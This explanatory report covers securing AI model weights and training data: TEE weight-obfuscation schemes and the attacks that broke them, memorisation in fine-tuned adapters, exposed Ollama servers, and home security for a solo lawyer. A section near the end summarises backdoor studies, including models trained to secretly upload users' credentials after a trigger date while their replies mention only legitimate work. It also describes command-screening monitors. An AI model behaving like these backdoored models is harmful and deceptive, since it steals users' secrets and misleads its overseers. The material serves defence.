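Suppose a layer has four weights in two columns, (3, 1) and (2, 5), and receives the input (1, 2). The correct output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 for the first column and 1 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 for the second. The TEE can have the GPU compute this without sending it the real weights.

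| Step | Who does it | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the real weights | TEE | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Multiply the columns by 2 and 3 | TEE | (6, 2) | (6, 15) |
| Swap the columns | TEE | (6, 15) | (6, 2) |
| Apply the input (1, 2) | GPU | 36 | 10 |
| Swap the results back | TEE | 10 | 36 |
| Divide by 2 and 3 | TEE | 5 | 12 |

In a real model, this saves the TEE a lot of work. For a layer with 4,096 columns of 4,096 weights, the GPU does about 16.8 million multiplications per token, while the TEE only reorders 4,096 results and divides each one.

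The disguise still reveals a lot, because scaling changes a column's length but not the ratio between its numbers, and swapping changes only its position. Suppose the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one whose columns are (3.1, 0.9) and (1.9, 5.2). The GPU's column (6, 2) has a large first number and a small second one, so it matches the first public column, and the attacker learns that the TEE swapped the columns. The ratio of the two matched columns' lengths suggests that the TEE multiplied by about 1.96. Dividing (6, 2) by 1.96 gives (3.06, 1.02), which is closer to the secret (3, 1) than the public column was.

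Real columns contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. This makes matching easier, because two unrelated columns of that length almost never point in the same direction.

The weakness is hard to avoid because removing the disguise has to take little computation. The TEE could hide the weights well by adding a random number to each one, but Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that correcting the result would then take as much computation as running the layer inside the TEE. Disguises that take less computation to remove use far fewer secret numbers than there are weights, so much of the structure remains visible.

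### Three rounds of disguises and attacks

TransLinkGuard (2024) put each layer's weights in a different secret order and used the TEE to rearrange the results between layers. CoreGuard, a later design, also relied on secret orders but needed less traffic between the TEE and the GPU. Zhou and colleagues complain that designers in this field tend to declare their schemes secure after showing that a few obvious attacks fail.

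In 2025 the paper *Game of Arrows* showed that five widely used disguises preserve the directions of the columns. Its attack, ArrowMatch, compared these directions with those in a public base model, much as in the example above, and then used the protected model's answers to correct the lengths. The paper also proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret column to each real column, changing its direction. The TEE can undo this with little extra work. The paper argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem on which some modern encryption relies.

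Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026 (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*). The scheme pushes every column along the same secret direction, so an attacker can find that direction by analysing the whole matrix at once. The attacker can then remove it from both the disguised and the public columns and match what remains. In six tests on language and image models, the attack found the right position for at least 99.92% of the hidden columns. It took under 12 seconds on BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, and did not require querying the protected model. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answers as the originals for 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

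Liu and colleagues also rejected the mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors, but its designers had only rewritten their scheme to look like that problem.

Adding more secret columns makes the copies worse. With 512 secret columns, the rebuilt BERT model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs. But by then the TEE had to do about as much arithmetic as it would need to run the protected layers by itself, so using the GPU no longer saved any computation.

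In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues analysed the whole family of disguises instead of a single scheme. They identified four basic methods and proved that every cheap combination of them has the form

(W + S + L) × D × Π

where W is the matrix of real weights, S changes a small fraction of them, L adds a mask built from a few secret columns, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. An attack that works on this general form therefore threatens every scheme in the family.

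The Collapse attack produced copies with an average accuracy of about 90% against TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and three other published schemes. An attacker with the real weights would have got 91%, and one who saw no weights would have got 62.5%. Some of the schemes regularly change how they disguise the weights, so that an attacker cannot accumulate clues. These changes help Collapse, because it can compare several disguised versions of the same weights to separate the disguise from the real weights.

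These results have limits. Zhou and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and only on classification tasks. Both 2026 attacks also assume that the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. A closed model trained from scratch would be harder to match, though the first two of Collapse's three stages do not use the public model.

Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise that mixes columns and rows together. It cut the average accuracy of copies to about 62%, no better than an attacker gets without seeing any weights. But they tested it only against the existing Collapse attack, and do not claim that it would resist an attack designed for it. Disguises have been broken in three successive rounds, so a developer has little reason yet to trust the new one with a valuable model.

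The new disguise is also slow. In the prototype, one of BERT-base's 12 blocks took about 900 milliseconds to process 768 tokens, and the GPU was calculating for only 5 milliseconds of that time. The rest was spent applying and removing the disguise and moving data. Better software would help, but the overhead could easily cancel out the GPU's speed advantage.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of how to attack or defend models on users' devices. About half of the defence papers dealt with model theft, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. Some defences may therefore look secure mainly because few people have tried to break them.

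### Copying a model by asking it questions

Even a TEE that hides the weights perfectly has to return answers, and a customer can use those to train an imitation by distillation. The 62.5% in Zhou and colleagues' tests gives a rough idea of what an attacker can get this way from very little data. The attacker there fine-tuned the public base model on 1% of the original training examples. The copy was poor, since guessing would have got half the answers right on several of the tests.

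A customer with a sealed server can collect far more data. A server that generates 1,000 tokens per second in total would produce about 2.6 billion tokens in a month. If the customer pays a flat licence fee, these answers cost little more than electricity. A cloud provider can close a suspicious account, but the developer of a model on an isolated server cannot see the questions. The sealed software could limit how many questions it answers, though customers who bought a server to run it constantly would object.

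Imitation does not recover the weights, usually produces a weaker model than the original, and requires computing power for training. But it limits how much money a developer should spend on protecting the weights, because a customer can always take some of the model's ability without them.

### Who can get past the hardware

A TEE is a serious obstacle to a remote intruder. On an ordinary server, an intruder who takes over the operating system can read prompts and weights directly. With a TEE, the intruder also needs a flaw like the one behind Staleus, and chip makers accept responsibility for many such flaws. Weights are safer than prompts here, because TDXRay shows which entries of a table a program looked up, which can reveal text but not the numerical values of the weights.

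A curious administrator already has the control that an intruder would have to gain. If the administrator uses only software, a TEE offers good protection, provided the operator installs updates promptly, closes leaks like the tokeniser's and lets users' devices check the surrounding software, as Apple does. If the administrator can also open the server unobserved for 15 minutes, the TEE may fail, and secrecy then depends on guards, cameras and colleagues.

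A government can also order the operator to cooperate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on TEEs at Google before moving to Apple, as saying the technology is "for making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". By that standard, a well-run attested service protects most people from routine or mass reading of their prompts, but someone a capable government has singled out should not rely on it.

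A determined owner with a laboratory can extract secrets from current hardware. The owner can damage several machines while practising and needs to succeed only once. Sealed deployment therefore also depends on contracts and on customers having more to lose than to gain from theft. Those safeguards may be enough for a hospital or a bank, but not for an intelligence service that buys a server through a front company. A developer should seal only models whose theft it could tolerate. The models named so far for Google's customer-held servers fit this rule, since they belong to its smaller Flash line. Chips that encrypt data differently at every write would make the dictionaries used in the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks useless, but customers would have to buy new servers to get them.

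## Protecting weights that one person holds

Someone who fine-tunes a model at home doesn't have to hide the weights from the machine's owner, as a sealed deployment does. They only have to protect them from other people, but have to do it without a security team.

With public weights, the owner only has to guard against tampering. The owner may also need to keep fine-tuned weights secret, because they can contain parts of the private documents they were trained on.

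### What a fine-tuned model remembers

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the public weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, the adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026) trained adapters on random text, which a model can reproduce only by storing it. They estimate that an adapter of common size for a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 10 MB. A collection of 5,000 letters takes up 12 MB, but letters compress far better than random text, so the whole collection might fit. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only part of this capacity.

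They also planted secret eight-digit numbers in the training data of a much smaller model. When a number appeared once, the adapter stored about 4.5 of the number's 26.4 bits, which left the equivalent of 4 million possibilities. When a number appeared four times, the equivalent of only about 180 possibilities was left.

How easily an outsider can extract such details depends partly on how often they appear in the training data. For *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training data of four small models, with between 1 and 50 copies of each. They then had the models continue the text that came just before each detail. The models almost never reproduced details that appeared once. With ten copies, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of them and Gemma 2 2B reproduced 88%. Gemma 3 1B reproduced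 almost none with ten copies but 62% with fifty.

This is worrying for case files and medical letters, where the same phone number may appear on every page. But repetition isn't the only factor. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) worked with about 26,000 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model repeated it. Models hardly memorised names in page headers, but they did memorise some names that appeared only in the documents they read, not in the answers they learned to write.

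The evidence on larger models is mixed. Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not consistently make models of 8 to 12 billion weights reveal more names. However, in *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) recovered the exact email address or phone number in 83 of 500 documents from the original training data of a 6.9-billion-weight model. Smaller models in the same family revealed fewer.

### Making the model forget

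Differential privacy is a training method that limits the influence of each example and adds random noise. Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted details in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would get about a third right, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma 2's from 87% to 74%.

Removing names before training takes fewer resources but gives incomplete protection. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites research in which attackers worked out many of the removed names from the surrounding text.

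A model that no longer reveals a fact may still contain traces of it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that had partly forgotten people's email addresses and fine-tuned them on the models' own guesses. In one test, this raised the share of addresses the model got right from 42% to 63%. The same method didn't help a matching model that had never seen the addresses. It worked much less well after deliberate unlearning, which trains a model to suppress chosen facts. The attack requires access to the weights, which is a good reason to keep them secret even if the model refuses to answer questions about clients.

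### The files around the model

Someone who copies the disk can usually learn more from other files than from the weights. Chat logs such as LM Studio's contain whole conversations. A document index, which helps the model find relevant passages, often contains the passages themselves. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes attacks that extract text from such an index just by asking the model questions. Some programs also save the KV cache to disk, and the cache can reveal prompts. The original training documents reveal the most, and many owners leave them on the same machine.

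The adapter is also easy to steal because it is small. An adapter for a 7-billion-weight model with 40 million extra weights at 16 bits each takes up 80 MB, which a 10-megabit connection can send in about a minute. The owner can't count on noticing such a short upload, though they might notice the longer upload of a whole model. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) shows that a simple program can often identify the subject area of an adapter's training data from the file alone.

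The owner should therefore encrypt the adapter, logs, index, saved caches and training documents together, and delete whatever is no longer needed.

### "Enterprise-grade" security in a household

"Enterprise-grade" has no fixed meaning, but RAND's three lower security levels show what it can involve. The table adapts their main controls for one person and gives rough US cost estimates.

| Level | Control in a company | Household equivalent | Cost | What is lost |
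|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Regular software updates | Automatic system updates and a weekly check of the model's program | Free | Some time; an update may break the setup |
| SL1 | Access only for those who need it | A separate account for the model, without administrator rights | Free | Easy file sharing |
| SL1 | Backup and recovery tools | Two encrypted drives, one in another building | $150–300 | Everything on them, if the owner forgets the password |
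| SL2 | Hardware security keys | Two keys, one of them a spare | $50–120 | Access to accounts, if both go missing |
| SL2 | Disk encryption | The operating system's built-in encryption | Usually free | Automatic restarts after a power cut |
| SL2 | Guarded buildings | A locked room, an alarm and a cable lock | $100–500 | Guards who respond at once |
| SL2 | A record of every copy of the weights | A written list of drives and files | Free | Automatic detection of new copies |
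| SL3 | Dedicated machines for weights | A second computer for email and browsing | $600 or more | The convenience of one machine |
| SL3 | Two independent layers of security | An encrypted disk, with the adapter encrypted again under another password | Free | Quick starts |

If a burglar unplugs a machine and carries it away, disk encryption keeps its files unreadable without the owner's password. It doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the machine while it is running, so the owner should shut it down before a long absence.

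A hardware security key is a small device that confirms a login only on the genuine website, so a fake page cannot use it to log in. It protects the owner's email, online backups and other accounts, but not the files on an unlocked computer.

Prompt updates have become more urgent now that AI can turn a published fix into a working attack, as Epoch AI showed with Firefox.

Some of the controls a company can use don't work for one person. A company can require two employees to approve any copying of the weights, but a sole owner approves everything, so an attacker has to deceive or threaten only one person. The owner could give a friend half of the password for the backups, but this wouldn't protect the weights in use, because the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. One person also can't watch for intruders around the clock, and RAND expects qualified staff to be available at all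 times at SL2 and above. SL2 also bars weights from local devices, so a fine-tuned model on a laptop fails that level no matter how careful its owner is.

A sole owner who lives alone with the machine has a security advantage over a company because there are no employees who might turn against them. RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

### Model files from strangers

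A downloaded model can run malicious code on the computer that opens it. Older files in Python's "pickle" format can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as ordinary malware, which existing scanners can look for. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only the weights and a short description of them. But some models come with separate Python code, and safetensors doesn't protect users who agree to run it.

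GGUF files can be dangerous too, because of flaws in the programs that read them. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27940* describes a flaw in older versions of llama.cpp through which a specially made file could cause the program to write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data outside the memory set aside for it, a common first step towards taking over a program. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (May 2026) listed several more flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF readers, including critical ones. Ollama had a flaw that let a file of under 1 KB crash the whole server, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026).

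A published hash helps the owner spot an altered file, but an attacker who takes over the developer's web page can replace both. A digital signature is stronger because the attacker would also need the developer's private key, although the owner has to get the matching public key from a trustworthy source.

### Hidden behaviour that no hash reveals

Neither a hash nor a signature helps if the developer planted harmful behaviour during training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models to work normally as agents until the computer's date reached 2026. After that, the models added a command that uploaded the user's passwords or other credentials in at least 99.6% of test requests. The models' replies mentioned only the legitimate work, and 18 standard benchmarks did not reveal the behaviour.

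The most practical defence tested checks each command before it runs. A small program screens all the commands and sends the most suspicious to a language model, which judges whether the user's request justifies them. This caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, adding about half a second per command on average. But every malicious command was the same upload, so the system may do worse against other attacks. A firewall that allows only approved connections would also have stopped that upload.

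A publisher can plant behaviour in a model that later lets the publisher steal the data an owner fine-tunes it on. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained models to repeat users' questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. The models still did this after someone else had fine-tuned them on private data. In a realistic test, the attackers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions by querying the fine-tuned model. The attack relies on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Owners can turn this setting off, and they can keep strangers from querying the model.

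Scanners can find some planted behaviour. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and tests them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

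Downloaded adapters can be harder to check. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer read one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed models' weights. It flagged 40 of 47 poisoned updates and none of 80 clean ones, but missed all 48 poisoned LoRA adapters. When it compared the models' outputs instead, it caught 41 of the 48, with one false alarm. A smaller model that could run locally flagged nothing when it read the weight summaries. A home user therefore has little chance of proving that a model is clean, and does better to limit what the model can do.

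### Servers left open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own computer. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* explains that changing one address in its settings, from 127.0.0.1 to 0.0.0.0, makes it accept connections from other machines. People often do this to use the model from a phone or another computer. A home router usually blocks connections from the internet unless the owner has set it to allow them, but a rented cloud server may have no such barrier.

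Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. In September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600, of which 1,500 answered test questions. That month, Cisco's researchers found only 1,139 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. According to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* by insecurestack, the same search found over 25,000 in April 2026, though better indexing probably explains part of the increase.

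The figure of 175,000 comes from a study by Censys and the security company SentinelOne. According to HackingPassion, the study covers 293 days of scans, so those servers were not necessarily all open at once. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* adds that 48% of them could let the model use tools, such as running code. A stranger who finds one of these might therefore be able to use its tools as well as its computing power.

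In May 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Ollama called Bleeding Llama, which probably affected over 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* explains that an attacker sends the server a specially made GGUF file, which causes it to copy parts of its memory into a new model, and then tells the server to upload that model to another machine. Neither step requires a login, and the stolen memory could include conversations and passwords for other services. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, but CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates security warnings, has described a similar leak in the part of Ollama that quantizes models.

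A virtual private network (VPN) is a safer way to reach the model from a phone. It creates an encrypted connection between devices that hold the right keys. With WireGuard, a free VPN program, the home machine doesn't reply to devices without a key. The owner can then set Ollama to accept connections only through the VPN. The phone should have its own key, so the owner can easily cancel it if the phone goes missing.

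### A lawyer with a Mac Studio

A lawyer who works alone might run a 27-billion-weight model on a Mac Studio to get drafts in a consistent style and quick answers about old cases.

To look up old cases, the lawyer should keep a separate document index for each client, which makes it easy to search or delete one client's files. The lawyer uses fine-tuning only for style, because the resulting adapter mixes all the clients' files together and a question about one case could bring up a detail from another. Before training, the lawyer removes names, numbers and duplicate documents from the files, and sets the program to train only on the answers.

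Before relying on the model, the lawyer tests whether it reproduces details such as phone numbers when given the text that came just before them in the original files. Maricato asked for 32 continuations of each passage and has released a free tool for this kind of test. If the model reproduces a client's details, the lawyer cleans the files further and retrains the model.

The lawyer then secures the machine:

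- The Mac stands in a locked room with disk encryption on, and the lawyer shuts it down every evening.
- The model runs in its own account, with no tools and no internet access. Email and browsing happen on another computer.
- The base model comes from its original developer in safetensors format, and the lawyer checks its hash.
- Two encrypted backup drives hold the adapter and client files. One of them is in a bank's safe deposit box.
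- The lawyer installs security updates within a few days and uses hardware keys for email and other important accounts.
- There is no access from a phone, since the lawyer rarely needs the model outside the office.

| Attacker | Do the measures work? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar | Yes, if the Mac is off | An unlocked Mac during working hours |
| Criminals scanning the internet for open servers | Yes | A later change to the settings |
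| Someone who sends fake login pages | Mostly | Persuading the lawyer to install a program |
| Developer of a poisoned model | Partly | Bad advice in a draft |
| Criminals who target this lawyer | They slow them down | Client files that pass through the other computer |
| Intelligence service | No | Almost everything, including a secret visit to the office |

The setup meets much of SL1 and parts of SL2 and SL3. It costs perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 on top of the Mac, including the second computer, and the main inconvenience is moving files between machines. Encryption may not help against a court order, because a judge might be able to make the lawyer unlock the files. The lawyer would then have to rely on lawyer-client privilege.

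### Is a home machine safer than a data centre?

Automated scans look for any machine with a known flaw, however little it holds, and home users are slower to install fixes than professionals should be. Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* found that only about 7% of an undated sample of 4,400 exposed servers ran the latest version of Ollama. Careful owners don't expose their servers, so this sample makes home users look worse than they are. Advocates of local models can also argue that a home machine is a much smaller target than a provider's servers, so skilled criminals have less reason to choose it.

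A client cares more about the chance that a breach includes their own file than about the size of the breach. If that chance were 1% a year on the lawyer's computer and 0.1% at a cloud provider, the provider would be ten times safer by this measure. These numbers are invented, but professionals with guards and constant monitoring probably do protect a machine better than one busy lawyer can.

However, the client's file is usually on the lawyer's computer already. Sending it to a cloud model leaves the 1% risk there and adds the provider's 0.1%. Running the model locally is therefore safer for this client if it raises the risk on the lawyer's computer by less than 0.1 percentage points. A model with no tools and no internet access could meet that standard, but an Ollama server open to the internet almost certainly would not.

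If a professional cloud company already holds the lawyer's files, copying them to a home machine creates another, probably weaker, place to steal them from. The lawyer might then do better to use an attested cloud service, or to copy only the files needed for the current case.
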